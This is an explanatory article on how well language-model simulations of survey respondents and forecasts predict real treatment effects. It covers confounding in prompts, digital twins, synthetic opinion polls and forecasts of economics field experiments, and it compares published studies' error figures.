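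To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask simulated people about traits that the treatment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. They measure how much the answers differ between the two conditions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. If 40% of simulated people name one party and 60% the other under the first condition, and the shares are 55% and 45% under the second, the distance is 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. In small samples, some distance arises by chance, and the test can't detect drift in traits that the researcher didn't ask about.

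Lin and colleagues applied the test to Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4, two versions of Qwen3, the older and smaller Gemma 3, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. In one experiment, a leading statement came before a political survey question. In two others, an assistant praised or criticized a book or a film. Traits that were supposed to stay fixed differed substantially between conditions across models and experiments, but not in every case. For example, GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 showed very little drift in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models are worse at inferring a person from context. If so, better models could make the problem worse. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since Gemma 3 drifted more than any other model in the political survey.

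### Adding details to the prompt

The obvious remedy is to specify more in the prompt, so the model has fewer details to fill in. Gui and Toubia created 500 personas for each product, with age, income, occupation, household size and other demographic details, and showed every persona every price. The demand curve moved closer to the human one but didn't match it.

In a test with Coca-Cola, they then fixed the rival's price as well, by stating in each prompt that a similar product from another brand cost $8.26, the usual price of the Coke. The simulated customers bought the Coke if it cost $8.26 or less and refused it if it cost a cent more. In a real shop, some customers never look at the other brand and some will pay extra for the one they like, so sales fall gradually as the price rises.

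Psychologists call this focalism. People who hear about one aspect of a choice give it more weight than they would in ordinary life. The prompt included the rival's price to hold it constant, but mentioning it changed how the simulated customer decided. With human data, an analyst can adjust for a rival's price after people have shopped, so the adjustment can't affect their choices. In a simulation, the adjustment has to go into the prompt before the customer chooses.

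*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) contains a milder case. Its simulated buyers chose between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, with Huggies priced at 30 cents. When Pampers cost less than that, they almost always chose it. Above 30 cents, demand for Pampers generally fell as its price rose, but it never reached zero and increased slightly at 35 and 40 cents.

The number of details matters too. As Gui and Toubia lengthened the personas from 14 details to 30, the error first fell and then rose. A researcher without human data could not tell when to stop adding details.

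The choice of details may matter more than their number. Lin and colleagues asked each simulated person for further traits under both conditions, picked one set of answers at random, and added it to the persona in both conditions. Adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift for several models in the political survey. Adding religion or answers to questions about the experiment's specific topic often reduced it. The estimated effects shifted over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. Lin and colleagues warn that a settled estimate can still be biased.

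*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a psychology study of cultural differences that used Chinese prompts for the simulated Chinese subjects and English prompts for the American ones. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the language of the prompts. The effect in the loan simulation was 14 times as large in English as in Chinese, which suggests how serious this problem can be.

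### Complete shops and newer models

A researcher can show the model a whole shop instead of listing details in a prompt. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash images of a simulated store with eight price-tagged products in each of 30 categories. When half of the products changed price by 20%, the price elasticity was −1.09, so a 1% price rise cut purchases by about 1.09%. Kim and colleagues cite elasticities of −0.70 for items at Walmart and −2.62 on average across published studies. The simulated response has the right sign and a believable size, though the range is wide. The program that runs the store includes its own price response, but most of the effect remained without it.

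This is a much better result than a demand curve that rises and then falls. It doesn't show whether the newer models or the fuller description caused the improvement, and a 20% price change is small compared with a doubling. When the models chose from a single shelf, their response to price still depended on the stated profile, and they responded when they played budget shoppers. A persona that mentions a tight budget may therefore create part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

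Images also bring confounders. In the single-shelf tests, the models identified their chosen product by the letter next to it. They favoured the letter A, in one case multiplying its odds by 8.8, and they favoured products near the top of the image more than people do. If a new pack always sits at the top left with the letter A, its apparent appeal includes the effects of the letter and position. Kim and colleagues separate these effects from the product's own appeal by moving products and letters around the shelf. Researchers can do this because they control both, but they can't vary a detail that the model has imagined and never written down.

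*TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes the simulator behind that study. The simulator sends the same shoppers through two versions of a store with the same random draws. The elasticities in Lee's tests range from −0.78 to −1.60. Reusing the draws removes chance differences between the two runs but not confounding, because each version gives the model a different price, and the model may still infer something from it.

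Newer models also do better on a question closer to policy. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax, from $20 to $3,000. The prompts stated the household's income and held the current water quality fixed. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 draws, even at $3,000. At that tax, GPT-4o mini still recommended voting yes 87% of the time, while support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

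Alexander and Kling point out that a general tendency to say yes would also produce the flat curves, so confounding may have nothing to do with them. When they asked Haiku for the most the household should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it voted yes to $3,000 for a household with a lower income. Sonnet 5 and Terra got the direction right, but their average valuations of cleaner water were about four and six times the human estimates, respectively.

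### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment in the prompt rather than blinding the model to it. If the prompt says that the researcher picked the price at random, the price is no longer a clue about the shop. The researcher can ask about one price per prompt or put several prices in the same prompt, which takes fewer prompts but may make the answers artificially consistent. In the simplest version, the researcher asks the model for the results of the whole study, without simulating a customer.

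In the first and simplest version, GPT-4o mini received a description of the 1,000 participants, the random prices and the survey question, and predicted what share would buy at each price. Its predictions were closer to the human answers than those from the blinded prompts or the personas, but still did not match them. Some of the improvement may come from the model forecasting the share directly instead of playing a customer.

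In further tests on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, telling the model that the price was random reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. Disclosure also helped after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reducing the error from 0.134 to 0.113, or by about 16%. Fine-tuning on blinded prompts does not remove the ambiguity, because training a model to answer one question correctly makes it answer the other wrongly. None of the models tested is current, so the size of the benefit for models of late 2026 is unknown.

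Describing the design can also introduce new clues. Gui and Toubia split the study into one experiment with prices up to the usual level and another with prices above it. GPT-4o mini gave different predictions for the same products, even when they told it that the range was arbitrary and should be ignored. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were more consistent, which suggests that better models can solve this part of the problem.

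Disclosing the experiment to the model also removes some of the protection that blinding provides. If the prompt says that it describes a price experiment, the model may return a falling demand curve because economics textbooks contain one. This would do little harm for groceries, since people do buy less at higher prices, but it would matter more for a policy whose effect contradicts the textbook prediction.

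Describing the experiment also cannot correct a model's errors about how people behave. A model can correctly treat the price as random and still misjudge how much shoppers care about it. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested a related remedy in simulations where agents influence one another, by giving the models neutral background information about the experiment. On a score for reproducing known effects, where higher is better, the simulations got 0.453 without the information and 0.433 with it. With historical material about classic studies, the score was 0.413. It rose to 0.520 when the prompt included the model's own earlier answer about the expected effect, but that increase was small enough to be chance.

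## Why realistic responses do not guarantee accurate effects

A simulation can match people's answers closely and still get the effect of a policy wrong, because the simulated effect is accurate only if the errors are the same in both conditions. Suppose support for a carbon tax averages 50 on a 100-point scale among people who have read nothing about it and 54 among people who have read a leaflet. Two simulations give the following averages.

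| | No leaflet | Leaflet | Effect of leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Simulation A | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| Simulation B | 42 | 62 | 20 |

Both simulations miss each average by 8 points, but in simulation B the errors go in opposite directions, so the leaflet appears five times as effective as it is. A researcher who knows only the size of the errors can't tell the two simulations apart.

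Comparing simulated answers with individual people's answers reveals little about whether the simulated effect of a policy is accurate, because people differ from one another far more than most policies change them. If predictions for individuals are off by 15 points on average, with errors that follow a bell curve, missing the leaflet's effect entirely raises the average error among its readers to only about 15.3 points.

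Statistical realism is how closely simulated responses match the averages, spread and group differences of human responses. Researchers often check it because they can do so with an ordinary survey, whereas checking an effect takes an experiment. But if they treat realism as evidence about effects, they assume that more realistic simulations usually produce more accurate effects.

### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

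Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this assumption against an experiment with known results. An international team had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to none. One intervention told people that 99% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming, and another asked them to write a letter from their future selves. The team measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, counted as the number of trees (up to eight) people planted by doing a web task. Li and Ji rescaled all three outcomes to run from 0 to 100.

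They then simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three small models that are now well behind the best. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household possessions, politics and estimate of the scientific consensus. For treated people, it also included the text of the intervention. For comparison, Li and Ji used ordinary least squares and LASSO regressions to predict the same answers from background characteristics.

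| Average error, in points | Regressions | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, all outcomes | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 |
| Effects, all outcomes | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Effects on belief | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Effects on policy support | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Effects on action | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |

The language models' average error was 1.07 times that of the regressions on individual answers and 2.10 times on effects. The gap varied, with Gemini coming close to the regressions on policy support and Claude coming close on action.

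The comparison favors the regressions because they were fitted to participants' answers in this experiment and the language models were not. The size of that advantage depends on how the regressions were fitted, which Li and Ji describe in two ways. Their methods section describes a separate regression for each condition. In that case the regressions were fitted to treated participants' answers, so it is no surprise that they predicted effects better. A supplementary table instead describes regressions on demographics fitted to all 12 conditions together. Random assignment makes the groups demographically alike, so such a regression, with no term for the intervention, would predict almost no effect for any intervention. The language models would then have done worse than guessing zero every time, which is a more damaging result.

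Some of the error in the table also comes from the experiment itself. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 in each group. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed effect in a typical country will differ from the true effect by about 2.5 points through chance alone.

### Choosing a prompt by its realism

Realism might still be a useful guide if making a simulation more realistic also made its estimated effects more accurate. An analyst who has not yet run an experiment can only tune the prompt on untreated people, so Li and Ji did the same. They tried five enriched prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. The prompt that matched best included the real answers of six similar people from the same country. They ran this examples prompt on the full sample, along with a values prompt that had the model reason about the person's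 values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering.

The examples prompt gave the most realistic individual answers in all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, the error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. This happened even though the six examples used to simulate a treated person came from people who had received the same intervention. The values prompt did not consistently make the answers more realistic, but it reduced the error in 8 of the 9 combinations and brought the overall error down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points.

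One possible reason, which Li and Ji don't test, is that their main measure of realism, the average absolute error, is lowest when the guess is the median, and the median can change a lot when the mean barely changes. Suppose 52% of untreated people and 48% of treated people plant all eight trees, and everyone else plants none. On the 100-point scale, the true effect is −4. Guessing 100 for every untreated person and 0 for every treated person gives the lowest average error, 48 in each group, but implies an effect of −100. Guessing 52 for every untreated person and 48 for every treated person gives the correct effect, but the average error is slightly higher, at 49.9.

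The real data on action probably look somewhat like this. Even the regressions missed by about 40 points on a 100-point scale, whereas a guess of 50 would miss by only 25 if people's answers were evenly spread. Many people must have planted either very few trees or nearly all eight. Another measure of realism, such as one that compares whole distributions, might therefore have led to a better choice of prompt.

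Realistic answers in a country also did little to predict accurate effects there. Across countries, the rank correlation between the error on individual answers and the error on effects was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries (Chile, China and Portugal) were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, when chance alone would produce one or two. The small national samples weaken this evidence, since noise in the observed effects would pull the correlation towards zero even if realism did predict accuracy. The comparison of prompts is stronger evidence because every prompt was tested against the same human results.

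Li and Ji repeated the work on two other climate experiments. One tested six ways to protect people against disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about the scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries.

| Experiment and prompt | Error on individual answers | Error on effects |
|---|---|---|
| 12 countries, plain prompt | 28.1 | 26.5 |
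| 12 countries, examples prompt | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| 12 countries, values prompt | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| 27 countries, plain prompt | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 27 countries, examples prompt | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 27 countries, values prompt | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the least realistic prompt gave the most accurate effects, so an analyst who picked the most realistic prompt would have picked the wrong one. The other results are mixed, which suggests that realism is an unreliable guide to accurate effects rather than a consistently misleading one. In the 12-country data, the examples prompt reduced error on both individual answers and effects, and the models did worse than the regressions on both. In the 27-country data, the models and the regressions were about equally accurate on both.

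### Simulated behaviour follows attitudes too closely

Li and Ji trace part of the problem to the link between belief and action. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action. Many people who worry about the climate will not do a web task to plant trees. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with the examples prompt and 0.75 with the values prompt, even though the model answered the belief and action questions in separate runs. If simulated people act on their beliefs this consistently, any message that changes their minds will also appear to change their behaviour.

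The values prompt produced the tightest link between belief and action but also the smallest errors on effects, so the excessive link, though a real flaw in the simulated data, can't be the main source of those errors. Some of that 0.75 comes from the prompt's instruction to work out behaviour from values and beliefs.

Li and Ji also tried to loosen the link by telling GPT-4o-mini that behaviour often changes less than opinion, or more slowly, because of habit, cost and social context. This instruction lowered the error on action by 2.1 points for the message about scientific consensus, hardly changed it for a message about shifting social norms, and raised it by 8.1 points for the letter from the future self. Telling the model to infer views and behaviour separately raised the error on action by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions. Both instructions generally improved the estimated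 effects on belief and policy support, which they did not target.

Li and Ji also tested three variants of the original consensus message, which attributes climate change mainly to human activity: a paraphrase, a weakened version in which the causes are "still under study", and a reversed version that blames natural processes such as solar cycles. With the reversed message, the model's overestimate of the effect fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support, as one would expect. The results for action made less sense, because weakening the message shifted the figure by 3.5 points in one direction and reversing it shifted the figure by 1.3 points in the other.

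No human participants read the edited messages, so these tests can show only whether a model responds coherently to what a message says. A model could pass them and still get the size of every effect wrong. But an analyst can run them before any experiment, and an erratic result is a good reason to distrust the model's estimate.

Li and Ji suggest a second cause, which is that some interventions work through experiences that the text doesn't contain. A participant who writes a letter from the year 2030 has to imagine being older in a hotter world, while the model only reads the instructions for the letter. In their tests, the simulated effects were more accurate for messages about social norms, which state their content outright, than for exercises of this kind.

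### Digital twins

If thin profiles make simulated respondents unrealistic, a natural remedy is to supply more information about each person. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from a detailed record of one real person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues collected answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. On questions held back for testing, the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy that people achieved when they answered the same questions twice. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human data.

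Many of those test questions came from well-known studies that could have been in the model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people to 19 further studies, many with new material. The 1,784 participants and their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, gave answers on 164 outcomes.

| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answer |
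|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the accuracy is 0.833. By this measure, random answers score 0.629, and adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts barely raises the twins' score. The full record did help the twins predict who would score higher than whom, which the correlation measures. Although the correlation of 0.197 is low, a conventional statistical model trained on 650 people's real answers to the same question stayed below 0.29. Much of what people said was therefore hard to predict from their records.

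The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their mean answers differed from the human means by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from a survey of ten people.

Several of the studies were experiments, so Peng and colleagues could also compare effects. Here are six of the comparisons.

| Change | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
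| Prompting people to consider accuracy before they share headlines | No clear effect | Better at favouring true headlines |
| Making green energy the default | More people chose it | No clear effect |
| Making organ donation the default | No clear effect | Strong effect |
| Adding an inferior decoy product | More people chose the target product | No clear effect |
| Adding a digital certificate to a luxury product | Product seemed more valuable | No effect |
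| Targeting adverts by demographic group | Seemed less fair | Seemed less fair, by a similar amount |

One default experiment asked about organ donation in the exact wording of a famous 2003 study, while the other asked about green energy in a modified scenario. The twins showed the textbook effect in the organ donation experiment but missed a real effect in the green energy one. Peng and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that the model's training text included the 2003 study's results. The experiment with accuracy prompts follows the same pattern. Earlier research had found that such prompts work for political news, and the twins behaved as that research would predict when the headlines were entertainment stories.

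The published findings may still be true despite these failures, since an effect can be real in one population or setting and absent in another. But policymakers often want to know how the effect differs between settings. A city can't use a twin that reproduces the literature to find out whether its own residents will respond differently.

### Synthetic opinion polls

Much of the recent criticism of simulated respondents concerns only whether they reproduce people's opinions, which is a separate question from whether they predict a policy's effects. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) presents a Pew Research Center test that compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith,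 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give nearly unanimous answers to some questions.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, reached a similar conclusion. One system came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and on voting intentions for Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample, 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The whole-sample error is smaller because errors for different parties can cancel. An earlier study described in Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* found errors of up to 4 points overall on frequently asked political questions, about 10 points on average for subgroups, and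 up to 30 points for the smallest groups.

The errors go in different directions, so they are hard to correct with a simple rule. Verasight's system pulled every party towards an even split, whereas the Pew twins made groups look more different than they are. Columbia University's DAPLab reports that richer descriptions of people made simulated answers more progressive, which might help to explain large errors for Republicans.

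None of these polls included an intervention, so they don't measure errors in effects, and a constant error in a group's opinions would cancel when the effect is calculated. Still, some groups have larger errors of both kinds. In Li and Ji's main experiment, Claude 3 Haiku's errors were larger for right-leaning people than for left-leaning people, by 5.3 points on individual answers and by 9.4 points on effects. The other two models had smaller gaps in the same direction. A poor match to a group's opinions is therefore a reason to check the effect for that group separately.

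### Whether stronger models do better

Newer models had brought little improvement in simulating opinion by early 2026. Peng and colleagues rebuilt their twins with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. In another Verasight study, *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that moving to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and more data about each person sometimes reduced accuracy. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced Verasight's error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

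There is less evidence about effects. Li and Ji tested no large models, and Peng and colleagues compared the newer models on individual answers rather than on treatment effects. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, using data from a 2010 Korean experiment on how people responded to 12 promotions for instant noodles. The data had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

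About 95% of people said they would buy one of the brands. Four of the ten models predicted a purchase every time, so their average error was only 4.8 percentage points even though they didn't respond to the promotions. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, had the same average error, and its purchase rates tended to be higher where the human rates were lower (a correlation of −0.20). Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with an error of 2.3 points and a correlation of 0.59. The test was hard because the human rates under the 12 promotions differed from their mean by only 1.3 points on average.

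The promotions had much more influence on which brand people chose, and most of the models did well on them. The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-5.2, 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.96, the highest, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model. Accuracy seems to have depended more on how visible the effect was than on how strong the model was.

A simulation can also fail in the opposite way, by giving unrealistic responses that are still useful for comparing treatments. When Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated how many packs of noodles people would buy, its average quantities rose and fell with the human averages across promotions, with a correlation of 0.77. Yet its distribution of answers was more than twice as far from the human one as a prediction that ignored the promotions and used the same human distribution every time. The simulation would still have helped a shop work out which promotions sell the most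 noodles. GPT-4 has shown a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses on a wider range of experiments. The economist Steve Bickley of QUT, an Australian university, notes that it often ranked treatments well while estimating their effects at about twice the real size.

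## How well models forecast the results of real experiments

The failures with climate messages and digital twins come from a few dozen interventions, which researchers simulated mostly with small or older models. Language models have done better on larger collections of experiments. Nobody supplied a causal model in these tests, yet the predicted effects were often about as accurate as the average of many human forecasts, and the newest models also predicted the size of the effects fairly closely.

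### Seventy survey experiments

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and her co-authors tested how well GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, predicts the results of survey experiments. They assembled 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They used GPT-4 to simulate respondents in each condition and took the differences between the average simulated answers as the predicted effects.

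The predicted effects in the *Nature* study correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses. Well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also produced high correlations. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

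GPT-4's accuracy is unlikely to come from having read the results during training. If it did, GPT-4 should have done worse on studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff, but the correlation for those studies stayed high, at 0.90 in the working paper. GPT-4 could still have drawn on similar experiments in its training text. That is a legitimate way to make a forecast, but it leaves open how much causal reasoning was involved.

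Bickley notes that GPT-4 also predicted the archive's results broadly well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. In the opinion polls described above, errors for Republicans were among the largest, so a model's accuracy in predicting a group's opinions doesn't reliably indicate how well it will predict that group's response to a message.

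### A high correlation with effects twice too large

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.85 because correlation ignores scale. Here are five imaginary messages, with effects in percentage points.

| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect | Half the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 4 |
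| D | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| E | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |

The correlation between the real and predicted effects is 0.85, and the predictions correctly identify the best and worst messages. But they miss by 3 points on average, the same error as predicting that every message has no effect. This is because the predictions are about twice the real effects, and a forecast of twice the real effect misses by as much as a forecast of zero. Halving every prediction cuts the average error to 0.6 points and leaves the correlation unchanged.

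A campaign that can run only one message needs only the ranking, and E would be a good choice. But if a message is worth paying for only when it moves opinion by at least 6 points, the raw predictions would lead the campaign to pay for C and E, even though none of the five messages actually moves opinion that much.

Correlations also depend on how much the real effects differ from one another. For messages B, C and D alone, the correlation is 0.24, although the predictions have not changed. This may partly explain why GPT-4's correlations were lower for the *Nature* study's second archive, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, than for the survey experiments. A megastudy is one large trial that tests many interventions on the same outcome, and interventions with the same purpose may have similar effects. Pooled expert forecasts of the megastudies had correlations comparable to GPT-4's, so the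 experts seem to have found them hard to predict too.

### Forecasting the direction of an effect

Survey experiments record what people say soon after they read something, while most policies are meant to change what people do. Field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings, are closer to policy. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as hiring discrimination, school incentives and household finance. Claude 3 Opus extracted 1,261 conclusions and wrote two false versions of each, one reversed and one saying that there was no relationship. A GPT model then read a description of the experiment and chose among the three versions of each conclusion.

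GPT-4o picked the true conclusion 78% of the time when the prompt told it to list the deciding factors first, and 75% of the time otherwise. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but that baseline is probably too low. Journals tend to publish experiments that found a relationship, so someone who never guessed "no relationship" might be right about half the time. The test also covered only the direction of effects. Chen and colleagues removed numbers, such as a 30% rise in income, from the conclusions.

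The model answered each question 20 times. It was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking again gives little warning of a mistake. It had some trouble with conclusions about ethical dilemmas, ethnicity and social norms, depending on whether the finding was positive or negative in tone. But topic and tone together explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy, so users have no good way to tell in advance which answers to distrust.

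Contamination is harder to rule out here than in the survey archive. GPT-4o's training cutoff was October 2023, and it was more accurate on papers from 2024 than on papers from any other year, which is evidence against memorization. However, economists often circulate a working paper for years before a journal publishes it, so the model may have seen many of the 2024 results. The experiment descriptions also came from finished papers. Chen and colleagues checked that the descriptions did not contain the conclusions, but researchers who know their results may describe a design in ways that hint at them.

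Policies often pass through committees, and a few researchers have asked whether models can forecast what groups will decide. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recreated three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, discussed as equals, or advised a leader. The human data covered 760 individuals and 771 groups. In the simulation, a GPT-4o agent with a persona from the original survey played each group member, and the agents exchanged messages in a shared chat before recording their decisions.

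The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six group comparisons. Coin flips would get at least five of six directions right 11% of the time, so this is modest evidence. Four of the six matched on a stricter test, which classed each effect as clearly positive, clearly negative or too uncertain to call. The closest match was on a choice between responses to an epidemic, where both people and agents took more risks when the options described lives lost instead of lives saved. That choice is a version of a famous psychology problem, and the human results had been public since 2022, before GPT-4o's training cutoff.

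The agents did not help identify who responds most. Zhu and colleagues compared people and agents on 108 ways a personal trait might strengthen or weaken an effect. The two fell into the same category in 91 of them (84%), but all 91 were cases where neither showed a clear pattern. The agents reproduced none of the 6 patterns that were clear in the human data.

### Results newer than the training cutoff

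In a paper that appeared in November 2026, Vivalt used the plans that researchers had registered for their studies and dated each result from its first public appearance in any form. Vivalt tested each model only on results that came out after its cutoff. These were results from January 2026 onwards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, from February for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and from May for GPT-6 Astra, which had a cutoff of 30 April.

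A new paper's findings may have been public before the paper was, so Vivalt also searched for earlier traces in companion papers, seminar abstracts, slides, authors' CVs and press reports. Vivalt excluded a paper if any of these hinted at even one outcome. One paper was excluded because of a remark to the media that did not mention the experiment. The models also had to report any result they recalled while forecasting. They reported none from the 39 papers that remained after the search, but they did report some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that the check can detect leaked results.

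Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the registered plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them for gaps, duplicates and unclear units. Neither model had the resulting papers. Most of the questions were then dropped, largely because the papers did not report a matching number.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from the plans | 14,103 |
| Matched to a reported result | 5,307 |
| Result can be converted to SDs | 3,171 |
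| Result is a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| Question and result ask the same thing | 1,519 |
| Final sample, after removing 60 complex interactions | 1,459 |

The final sample came from 36 papers. The reviewers who judged whether a question matched a result did not see the forecasts, so they could not favour pairs that made the models look good.

Converting effects to standard deviations (SDs) puts test scores, spending and employment on one scale. The SD measures how much an outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)). In the imaginary city, 55% of untrained jobseekers find work, so the SD is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.50. The course raises that rate by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.10 / 0.50, or about 0.20 SD.

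### Forecast errors against simple benchmarks

Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 SD and a mean error of 0.098 SD. On the city's scale, these are about 2.6 and 4.9 percentage points. By comparison, the result of the city's lottery, with 1,000 people in each arm, would be off by more than 1.5 points about half the time by chance alone.

Small errors are easy to achieve when the effects are small, so the table compares the forecasts' mean squared errors on Astra's sample with those of two benchmarks. One benchmark always predicts zero. The other predicts, for each paper, the mean effect in all the other papers. This gives it an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known those results when making the forecast. Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight.

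| | Papers weighted equally | Questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0177 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0180 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0176 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0166 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0244 |
| Mean of other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0254 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0255 |

Astra's squared error was 39% lower than the mean benchmark's and 47% lower than that of predicting zero when papers were weighted equally. Both margins were 36% when questions were weighted equally. The change was greater in the other models' longer sample, which starts in January, where GPT-5.5's margin over the mean benchmark fell from 57% to 46%. GPT-5.1, the oldest model, lost nearly all of its advantage on Astra's sample when questions were weighted equally.

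The weighting matters because two studies supplied 69% of the 862 questions. An audit of racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions supplied 275, and an experiment with newspaper subscriptions in Brazil supplied 319. A councillor with a new policy needs to know how well a model would forecast a new paper, so weighting papers equally answers her question better. But the result then rests on 21 studies, and a few badly forecast papers contributed much of the error.

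Some of what looks like forecasting error is noise in the experiments. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the published estimate, by an amount whose square averages the squared standard error (SE) of the study. Vivalt therefore subtracts it:

adjusted error = Σ wᵢ[(fᵢ − τ̂ᵢ)² − SEᵢ²],

where fᵢ is the forecast, τ̂ᵢ the reported effect and wᵢ the weight of the question. This was possible for 538 of Astra's questions. On those, the mean squared error fell from 0.024 to 0.015, so about two fifths of it came from chance variation in the studies. The adjusted errors of the two benchmarks were 0.032 and 0.038.

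Unlike GPT-4, Astra did not forecast effects twice as large as those reported. A line fitted to its forecasts and the reported results has a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, and Fable 5's slope is 0.90. The difference from GPT-4 could be due to the newer models, to forecasting results directly instead of simulating respondents, or to the different kind of studies. No one has yet separated these explanations.

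The newer models differ too little to guide a choice between them. When Vivalt ran the same questions through Fable 5 again, the model's error on the sample from February onwards fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296. That change is larger than the gap between Astra and any other model in the table except GPT-5.1.

Two further checks address whether the models had information about the results. Leaks would make the models forecast some papers unusually well, so Vivalt removed the best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half the sample. Each model still beat the mean benchmark on the remaining papers. The second check concerns pilot findings in the plans themselves. The nursing-home plan reported racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from a pilot study, and two other plans in Astra's sample also included pilot findings. Without those three papers, only 251 questions remain, but Astra's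 error is 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the mean benchmark. A plan revised after early results came in could still have revealed something about them, and Vivalt accepts that no screen can rule this out completely.

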